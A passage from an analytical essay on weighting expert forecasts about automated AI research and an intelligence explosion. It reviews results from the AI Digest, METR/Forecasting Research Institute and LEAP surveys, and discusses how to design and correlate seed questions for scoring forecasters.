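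On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly what calibrated forecasters would achieve. That is encouraging, but five results are too few to establish calibration, however many people forecast each one. (The OSWorld percentage may also be too high, because Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.)

The near-perfect median on FrontierMath was also partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. Combining the two groups gave a median that was almost exactly right. Scores for individual forecasters also have to allow for timing, because otherwise someone who answered a week later may look more skilled.

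Benchmark scores are also less reliable than they appear. The final RE-Bench score comes from a model that attempted only five of the seven tasks, and newer models that hadn't been tested on it might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks mid-year.

### Revenue and risk levels were harder

The respondents expected the three companies' revenue to more than triple, but actual revenue was nearly twice their median forecast. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, since revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. This explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have produced at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. The eight people who answered the same question in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* forecast $16.3 billion. Adding their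 forecasts would not have helped, because they also underestimated revenue.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' dangers. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many doubted that a model could give novices meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. Any seed question that depends on a company's own ratings carries this risk.

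So the same people forecast benchmark results fairly well, but outcomes outside benchmarks much less well. One likely reason is that benchmarks have clear past scores to extrapolate from, while data on AI's effects are scarcer. There were only a handful of questions of each kind, so the difference could also be partly chance.

The gap matters for an intelligence explosion because automating AI research involves changing how companies work as well as raising test scores. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves enormous codebases and many tasks at once. A forecaster could predict every RE-Bench score correctly and still be wrong about when a company will no longer need its researchers.

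### Short and long timelines scored about the same

People who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The two groups therefore disagreed about the near future as well as the distant one, unlike the two sides in the tournament. Their accuracy on the benchmark questions was similar, with an average score of −0.014 for people with shorter timelines and 0.059 for those with longer timelines. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39).

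Weighting forecasters by these scores would therefore have favoured neither set of timelines by much. But the survey included few sceptics, since 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040. It mainly compared people with short timelines to people with somewhat longer ones, so it doesn't show how someone who expects the change in 2080, or never, would have scored.

Some disagreements about timelines wouldn't show up in benchmark forecasts. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median date for artificial general intelligence was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. One crucial point they disagree on is how closely progress on benchmarks tracks progress towards general intelligence. Two people like this could give identical answers to every benchmark question and so receive identical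 weights.

### What the best individual scores can tell a regulator

Some well-known forecasters did very well. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting competitions, came 14th. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff members Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Kokotajlo was eighth among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement, so his overall rank probably understates how well he did. These are only the staff who agreed to be named. Lifland, who chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, had committed to anonymity on the public rankings.

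The results suggest that people with aggressive timelines can be good at forecasting the next year of AI. Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst, relative to other forecasters, on RE-Bench, the benchmark closest to AI research itself, where they expected a higher score than the one recorded. But their forecasts may look worse than they were because newer models had not been tested on it.

Cotra reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks. Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was only slightly more accurate than the median respondent's. She placed third in this survey despite a large error on the question that most directly measured AI's commercial use.

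The 2026 edition closed to new forecasts in January 2026, and its questions run to the end of the year, so there are no final scores yet. Cotra's blog gives some of her predictions for the same period, including one about METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. When she wrote, the longest reported horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, and METR needed new tasks to measure a 24-hour horizon accurately.

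Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. She defined this as a leading company being able to dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed on relevant benchmarks. She came third out of hundreds of people by forecasting test scores, risk ratings, revenue and a poll. None of those questions was about how fast a company's research would go without its researchers, so her rank gives a regulator little reason to put more weight on this forecast.

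## Panels asked about automated AI research

Two other projects have asked forecasters more directly about automated AI research. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 people experienced in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters. The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has sent hundreds of experts new questions roughly every month since June 2025.

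### A year of progress every four months

The pilot's main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast. Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

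Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grew tenfold a year between 2018 and 2024, or a millionfold in all. Progress three times as fast would produce the same millionfold increase in two years, or a thousandfold each year. A year of the earlier progress would then take four months, which is at the mild end of what people mean by an intelligence explosion. The definition is also broader than an intelligence explosion, because companies could meet it by buying far more chips, without AI doing any research. Neither group thought this likely. Both expected the biggest acceleration in the improvements developers make after a model's main training run.

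It would be hard to tell whether the event had happened. No single benchmark can compare models very far apart in ability, so METR imagined a panel of experts who would judge each model's economic value. Some participants still seem to have understood the terms differently. The last two-year period that could count begins at the start of 2027.

### Where the experts and superforecasters disagreed

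The median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. METR then asked for the same probability under several imagined test results. Scores above human level on RE-Bench, whose problems take about a day, made little difference to the forecasts because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. On the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median forecast was 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

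METR concludes that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement. But nearly all the change in forecasts came from the superforecasters. Someone who gives the acceleration an 8% chance overall and an 18% chance if AI passes the month-long test can't give AI more than a 44% chance of passing (8 divided by 18). Someone who answers 20% and 20.5% to the same two questions must either be almost sure that AI will pass or think that passing hardly matters. We can't tell from the medians which of these the experts believed, since the person in the middle may be different for each question.

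METR also asked participants to suppose that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. On that assumption, the expert participants thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. Like the engineer and the economist in the earlier example, they disagreed about what would happen after automation, so better evidence about what AI can do would not settle the disagreement.

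The groups were furthest apart on what an acceleration would do to the world. Both estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy consumption within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained when the groups assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, because both groups' forecasts rose by similar factors.

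The participants' written reasons explain part of this. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. Superforecasters disagreed about whether it meant AGI, but expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events in either case. The two groups were therefore partly forecasting different situations, and weighting their forecasts differently cannot correct for that.

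### What 18 people can show

The median of eight answers lies halfway between the fourth and the fifth, so one person changing their answer can move it. Even if the eight experts had been a random sample of AI forecasters, a 93% confidence interval for the median of all such forecasters would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. METR instead invited people with research experience in machine learning or experience of forecasting AI, and only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. METR calls the sample unrepresentative, and it calls some of the medians fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

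The gap between 20% and 8% is therefore weak evidence that experts and superforecasters in general disagree about acceleration. The gap on extreme events is harder to attribute to chance, because the experts' medians were at least 36 times the superforecasters'. The pilot was more useful as a test of the questions, and it suggested that results on month-long projects would change people's minds but RE-Bench scores would not.

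The institute's full write-up also compares the forecasts with participants' accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions. Cooke's early work found that accuracy on such questions did not predict how well experts would do in their own field, so it is a poor basis for weighting the forecasts.

### How LEAP chooses its experts

LEAP is far larger, with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute plans to survey them for at least three years, asking five or six questions each time. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and spend about 44 minutes on each survey, while superforecasters spend about 90.

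The organisers weighted by reputation when choosing whom to invite, seeking prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. They invited highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff of AI companies, researchers at think tanks and people from *Time* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI. Of the roughly 4,000 people on the organisers' lists, 280 (7%) took part. Others joined on a colleague's recommendation. To avoid recruiting only like-minded people, the organisers asked respondents to suggest two experts they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

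The organisers weight the panel's answers so that respondents resemble the experts on the original lists. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited, so their answers count for less. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited, so their answers count for more. Computer science, economics, industry and policy each get a quarter of the total weight. The adjustments don't take the experts' accuracy into account, and they barely changed the main results.

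The institute usually reports each group's median. It reports means when people have to divide 100% among several options, because medians may not add up to 100%. For example, if three people each put 100% on a different option, every option's median is 0%.

Murphy and colleagues also build linear pools from the experts' forecasts. On average, 51% of a pool's variance comes from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty, so the choice of weights could matter. But computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists seldom differed significantly as groups, so giving one profession more weight would change the panel's forecasts very little. The similarity between groups is surprising because company researchers and academics had quite different expectations in interviews by Field and colleagues.

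### Forecasts that AI soon passed

LEAP's fourth survey (Wave 4) covered AI research and development and ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

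The set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post, so a few more correct answers could look like five years of progress in a few weeks. The median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. A model that could solve a fifth of such problems would get at least five out of 15 right about one time in six. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but a single result on 15 problems is a noisy way to rank the forecasters.

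Other forecasts were also too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares LEAP forecasts, including his own as a panellist, with what had happened by October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), best score in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath, best score by the end of 2030 | 75% (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
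| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of US work assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | About 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated AI more than experts did, as they had in the 2022 tournament. He argued in early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. His LEAP forecasts were mostly higher than the panel's but still too low on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro.

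The forecasters' error on AI at work was partly due to the background information the institute gave them. It included a starting figure of 2% of work hours, taken from an early version of a study. The later version implied about 4.1% for November 2024. A panellist who expected AI's share to double would have answered 4% and looked too cautious. Scores on this question would therefore partly reflect the institute's starting figure.

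### AGI by 2050, if it comes this century

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecast for AGI's arrival as 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

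These dates are easy to misread, because both assume that AGI comes before 2100. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave that an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so on these figures the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40% for experts. They gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065, again assuming that AGI comes this century. The overall chance would therefore reach 50% in the late 2050s. (Multiplying medians is only a rough guide, for the reasons given earlier.)

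In Waves 1 and 8 of the same survey, panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A change in respondents could not have caused these increases, but it could affect comparisons between the AI Impacts surveys, each of which had a different set of respondents.

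Panellists also forecast METR's time horizon, but at an 80% success rate instead of the 50% in Ajeya Cotra's forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%, so the 80% horizon is always shorter.

When Wave 8 opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks later and with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to both median forecasts for the end of the year.

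The median expert also gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster expected faster progress here, with a date of 2028. Both dates look late, because even if the horizon doubled only once a year from the Mythos figure, it would pass eight hours in about September 2027.

In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, but these are 50% horizons measured on a new set of harder tasks. They can be compared with Cotra's forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but not with the panel's 3.4 hours.

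### A Millennium Prize problem, 14 years early

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by various dates (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and a quarter gave less than 30%. A year later OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

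The answer is already yes by the ordinary meaning of the question, but the official resolution could take longer. If the institute waits for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which chose the problems, to recognise the solution, the question might not affect anyone's score for years.

If the question resolves yes, a forecast of 60% will earn a respectable Brier score of 0.16, while 81% will score 0.04 and 30% will score 0.49. The panel's forecast for 2040 was reasonable, but forecasts for earlier dates may look much worse. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which would score 0.86 if that question also resolved yes.

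Scoring LEAP's long-range questions now would give too much weight to panellists who expect rapid AI progress, because a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Suppose a survey has 100 such questions, half of which will eventually resolve yes, and someone answers 90% to all of them. If an analyst scores the questions as they resolve, this person will have a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.01 until the deadline, and then a final score of 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The FrontierMath question for 2030 has a similar problem, because the best score so far can only rise.

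### Forecasting what the panel will say

Some LEAP questions have no outside source for the answer, so the institute plans to settle them by asking the panel. In Wave 1, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The rapid scenario includes AI that can compress years of research into days, weeks or months, but also AI that can write prize-winning novels and robots that can fix plumbing. The institute asked panellists "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for reality.

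The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world that most resembled this scenario. Readers objected that the panellists had forecast a share of votes, which isn't a probability. A candidate who expects to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

Two hypothetical panellists could both predict that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", but for different reasons. The first is certain of that share and certain that most of the others will choose "moderate", so she gives "rapid" no chance of winning the vote. The second gives rapid progress a 20% chance of happening. He thinks 75% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% would choose it if it didn't, so he expects a share of 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 10% = 23%.

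In November 2025 the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but it does not give a regulator the probability that the original sentence seemed to provide.

This gap affects later surveys too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers Wave 9, the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A regulator would need the probability of each scenario to combine these into one estimate, and the Wave 1 answers don't include it.

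The AGI question in Wave 8 also depends on the panel's opinion, since it resolves when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists. The 80% is a probability, because the institute asked how likely that majority was. But someone who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks the panel will take five years to agree that it exists should answer 2040. The date also depends on who is still on the panel by then.

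Scores based on such questions would reward skill at predicting colleagues. Like the similar score in the 2022 tournament, they may not identify people who are good at predicting events.

### What LEAP has and what it has not published

LEAP already has much of what performance weighting needs. The same people give dated forecasts each month, many of the questions resolve against outside data, and the institute writes the resolution criteria in advance. Panellists can skip questions on which they have inside information. The institute plans prizes for accuracy and uses proper scoring rules. For an expert's 25th percentile, for example, an overestimate is penalised three times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, so experts can expect their best score by reporting their true 25th percentile.

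Cooke's method would need some adjustment for LEAP, which usually asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A calibrated panellist should therefore have a quarter of the true values in each of the four bins. Expert G in the earlier example, with five of 20 values in each bin, would appear very poorly calibrated on Cooke's usual percentiles but perfectly calibrated on LEAP's. LEAP's percentiles also provide little evidence of how well people judge extreme outcomes, which matter most for an intelligence explosion.

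Missing answers are another difficulty, because an analyst would have to compare people who had answered different questions, some much easier than others. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first two waves, but by only 4% between the second and third.

After Wave 4, the Forecasting Research Institute said it looked forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters and seeing what they believed about other topics. It does not appear to have published the results. Neither its Wave 9 summary nor its Wave 10 summary, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, includes accuracy scores or performance-weighted forecasts.

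The closest published analysis concerns members of the public whose accuracy the institute knew from earlier studies. Murphy and colleagues found only weak correlations (−0.2 to 0.27) between that accuracy and the same people's LEAP forecasts. More accurate people tended to expect more investment in AI but less progress on several applications, including the Millennium Prize problems. Weighting the public's forecasts by past accuracy would therefore have slightly lowered the estimated chance that AI would help solve one of these problems, which it did a year after the forecasts were made.

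## Choosing questions that can score experts on recursive self-improvement

LEAP's questions are starting to resolve, but many are about things like how much Americans use AI at work. Someone who forecasts those well may know little about how AI research is done, so to weight opinions on an intelligence explosion, an organiser needs seed questions about the process that would cause one.

### What a seed question has to do

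A seed question has to resolve within months, because the regulator needs the weights long before the target question resolves. The experts must not know the answer when they forecast, or be able to change it. The seed question should also draw on the same knowledge as the target question.

Seeds that do all of this are hard to find. Benchmark scores come out quickly and anyone can check them, but they are only indirectly related to an intelligence explosion. A better question would be how much AI speeds up a company's research, but the company's own staff see that figure first and may be the only people who ever do.

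It helps to divide the target into parts and find seed questions for each. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. The table combines some of these with figures that METR and the companies have already published.

| Part of the target | Candidate seed | Who could publish the answer | Main difficulty |
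|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research automated | Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision (26% in August 2026) | Anthropic | Staff see the figure first |
| Share of research automated | Growth in METR's 80% time horizon over six months | METR | METR may not test every model |
| Speed-up of researchers | Time that AI saves in the next randomised productivity trial | METR or a university | Trials are slow and expensive |
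| Speed-up of researchers | Value that technical workers say AI adds to their work in March 2027 | METR | People may misjudge it |
| Returns to research effort | Fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed benchmark score | Epoch AI | Companies rarely disclose training compute |
| Returns to research effort | Growth in the number of researchers at frontier companies | Outside researchers | Job titles are ambiguous |
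| Compute limits | Share of a company's computing power that goes to experiments, training runs and its own AI agents | The company, or outside estimates | Commercially sensitive |
| Tasks that resist automation | Whether METR's staff find any AI-designed evaluation useful in the next round of tests | METR | Depends on a few people's judgement |
| Tasks that resist automation | Share of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI that needed human intervention (over half in the first round of figures) | OpenAI | Staff see the figure first |

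The seed questions on returns to research effort belong together, because *r* compares growth in results with growth in effort. Even together, their answers would not be enough to determine *r*. Chan and colleagues point out in their paper on the intelligence explosion that a good estimate also needs data on how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI agents that do research.

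Lines of code would make a poor seed question about how much AI speeds up researchers. METR (2026) suggests that AI may use more than twice as much code as a person to do the same thing, and people may also use AI to write low-value code that they wouldn't otherwise have written. A randomised trial is much better evidence because it compares the same kind of work with and without AI. A survey costs less. METR (2026) asked people who use AI for technical work how much value it added around March 2026 and how much they expect it to add in March 2027, so repeating the survey next spring would give an answer to score forecasts against.

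Seed questions about tasks that resist automation need less obvious sources. In November 2026 METR had AI models design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks require judgement about what is worth doing, which AI would need to run a research programme without people.

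### Answers that company staff know or control

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company had reached the goal by its own measurements. OpenAI had also chosen the target, defined the term and decided when to publish. An employee who forecast this correctly might simply have seen the internal data.

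The same report has other figures that would make useful seed questions for outsiders. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, although its computing power had also grown a lot. Staff can influence such numbers by running more agents, whether or not the agents do anything useful.

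Using an outside evaluator only partly solves the problem. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's recent study of the company, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If a seed question depends on the next such study, the company could prevent the question from resolving by refusing access, and outsiders may be unable to check the answer.

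The simplest precaution is not to score people on questions about their own employer. Anthropic's staff could still forecast OpenAI's figures, and vice versa. The organiser would then have to base the main comparison on questions that everyone was allowed to answer.

### Results that depend on the method

A seed question has to specify how to measure its answer, because the measurement method can affect the result, as it can for METR's time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

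It is safer to ask how many times longer the time horizon will become than how many hours it will reach. If the measured horizon is always twice the true one, the error cancels out. This works only while the test stays the same. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and none of that change came from new models. The question should therefore specify the version of the test and what happens if there is no result, because METR warns that it may test a model late or skip it.

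Estimates of acceleration are even more sensitive. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares two of Anthropic's own estimates, which differ only in the model at which the faster trend begins. Progress is 1.86 times as fast as before if that model is Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it is Opus 4.6. An expert who expected progress to double in speed could be almost exactly right or badly wrong, depending on a choice of starting model that has nothing to do with the forecast.

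Some tests also become too easy before they can separate good forecasters from bad ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI can reproduce the results of research papers. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the best ones had reached the top of the scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR now finds it harder to measure the abilities that matter for AI research. Opinion may replace tests that are no longer useful. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests by February 2026, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

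### When AI progress surprises everyone

Cooke's calibration formula assumes that the seed questions are independent, but questions about AI often aren't. If progress is faster than everyone expected, the true values will fall near the top of everyone's ranges on many questions, and a well-calibrated expert will look overconfident or biased.

A single jump in AI progress can upset many forecasts at once, as happened on a small scale in early 2026. Anthropic's best score on a combined index of benchmarks rose by about eight points in the two months before the company introduced Mythos Preview, a gain that had previously taken about six months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* admits that its author, a forecaster who had recently published a piece about the future pace of AI, "completely failed to anticipate this". Anyone who had answered 20 benchmark questions in January would have been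 surprised by the same jump on question after question.

Calleo measures how much information is lost when seeds are correlated. Two seeds are positively correlated if the true value of one tends to fall high in an expert's distribution when the true value of the other does. The design effect is the factor by which these correlations inflate the calibration statistic, on average, for a perfectly calibrated expert. The effective number of seeds is the actual number divided by the design effect, so 20 seeds with a design effect of 2 are worth 10 independent ones.

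If every pair of *N* seeds has the same correlation *ρ*, and experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, then

effective number of seeds ≤ *N* / (1 + 0.271 × *ρ* × (*N* − 1))

The table shows the most that a set of seeds can be worth.

| Number of seeds | Correlation of 0.25 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 5.6 |
| 40 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Any number | 14.7 | 7.4 |

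With a correlation of 0.25, doubling the number of seeds from 20 to 40 adds the equivalent of about two independent questions, and adding more seeds can never bring the total above about 15. These limits are too high because the formula leaves out some smaller terms. Including them lowers the values for 20 seeds to about 7.7 and 4.0.

Suppose that, out of 20 true values, none falls in an expert's lowest bin, four fall in the next, 11 in the next and five in the highest. Her ordinary calibration score is 0.003. If the 20 seeds carry only as much information as 8.7 independent ones, the analyst can correct for this by putting 8.7 into the formula in place of 20, which raises the score to 0.11. Cooke's software already has a setting that does this, but nobody had a principled way to choose its value before Calleo's paper.

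Adding more seed questions can make the uncorrected score less reliable. A perfectly calibrated expert should score below 0.05 about 5% of the time. In one of Calleo's simulations with correlated seeds, such experts scored that low 10% of the time with 10 seeds, 26% with 30 and 62% with 100. The formula counted each extra question as independent evidence against the experts, even when their errors all came from the same surprise.

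If everyone's forecasts were too low, something may have happened that nobody could reasonably have expected, or the whole panel may have had the same wrong idea about AI. A single set of results looks the same in both cases, so no correction can distinguish them. A surprise can also make someone whose forecasts were unreasonably high look like the best-calibrated member of the panel.

Nobody seems to have estimated the correlation for questions about AI research, but it is probably well below 1. In the AI Digest survey about 2025, results were better than the median forecast on cybersecurity and computer use but worse on software repairs.

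### Weights without a cut-off

Calleo also simulated how correlated seed questions affect the weights. Each simulated panel had eight experts and 20 seed questions. In one version half the experts were badly calibrated, and in the other most were well calibrated. Calleo set the weights using the seed questions, then scored the pooled forecasts on 40 new questions with a proper scoring rule.

Performance weights with no cut-off, which gave every expert some weight, reduced the average penalty by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With Cooke's optimised cut-off, the results Calleo tabulates ranged from a 6% reduction to a 1% increase. The optimised version put nearly all the weight on one or two people and so lost most of the benefit of averaging. This supports Aspinall's preference for a cut-off low enough to include everyone.

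Real panels may gain less than the simulated ones did. The simulated experts, by design, kept the same skill from the seed questions to the new ones, and some were much worse than others. If a panel of AI researchers is as evenly matched as DellaVigna and Pope's academics, unequal weights would mostly reflect luck. That is a reason to keep the weights close to equal unless the seed questions show large differences in skill.

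Correcting the scores for correlation did not improve the pool. When the seeds were most strongly correlated and half the experts were badly calibrated, weights without a cut-off reduced the penalty by 17% with the ordinary scores and 14% with the corrected ones. The ordinary scores marked every expert down too much, but they marked the badly calibrated experts down most. The correction is still worth making when an organiser tells a regulator how strong the evidence about each expert is.

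### Choosing a better mix of seeds

The best way to limit how many seed questions a single surprise affects is to ask about things with different causes. If 20 seeds came in five groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups, they could be worth up to 14 independent seeds, compared with fewer than six if all 20 were correlated at 0.5. In practice the groups would overlap, because better AI would affect benchmark scores, productivity trials and hiring. But hiring also depends on money, and computing power depends on chip deliveries and electricity.

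The groups can also be periods of time. Twenty questions that all resolve in June may be affected by the same surprise, while five resolving each quarter for a year could be affected by up to four. Using several periods also helps separate bad luck from bias, since an expert whose forecasts are too low every quarter for a year is probably biased. Calleo recommends keeping related seed questions together when testing the weights out of sample. Otherwise the same surprise appears in both the training and test sets, and an expert who was lucky once gets credit twice.

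Some seed questions should cover areas where progress may disappoint. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If every seed question comes from an area where AI is improving quickly, an expert who is optimistic about everything will score well. Including questions about benchmarks like WeirdML rewards experts who can tell where AI will improve and where it won't.

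### Would good forecasters see a break in the trend?

Even a perfect set of seed questions would resolve before an intelligence explosion, which would break the trend. Someone who always expects the recent trend to continue could have an excellent record until the explosion began and then be completely wrong. The same could happen to someone who had correctly dismissed a long run of false alarms.

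A period without a sharp acceleration does little to show which expert judged its probability correctly. For example, if one expert gives an acceleration a 1% chance each quarter and another gives it 10%, two years without one favour the first expert by a factor of only about 2.1, which is (0.99 / 0.90)⁸. A single acceleration would then favour the second by a factor of 10. Until one happens, good scores on other questions provide almost no evidence about which of them is right.

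The near-zero correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs in the 2022 tournament makes the objection stronger. There are three partial answers to it.

**Conditional questions.** An organiser can ask experts how likely an explosion would be if some earlier event happened, and how likely if it didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute calls a branching set of such questions a conditional tree. Suppose an expert gives an explosion by 2030 a 15% chance. She also gives a 40% chance that AI will be able to do month-long research projects by the end of 2027, and would raise her explosion forecast to 30% if it could and lower it to 5% if it couldn't. These answers are consistent, since 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. Learning whether AI could do such projects would move her explosion forecast by 12 percentage points on average.

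She might also be 95% sure that AI will pass some easier test. If passing would raise her forecast only to 15.5% and failing would lower it to 5.5%, she should expect the result to move her forecast by less than one point. A question about month-long projects is therefore much better for her tree, as it was for the superforecasters in the pilot by METR and the institute.

A tree of conditional questions lets the organiser score experts on each branch that resolves. It also shows whether experts change their minds as they said they would. But nobody can score the last branch, the chance of an intelligence explosion once its preconditions are in place, until those preconditions are met.

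Some measurements should change early in an intelligence explosion, before its effects are obvious. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of improvements in algorithmic efficiency. If experts forecast these measurements every few months, their scores would start to reflect a break from the previous trend soon after it began.

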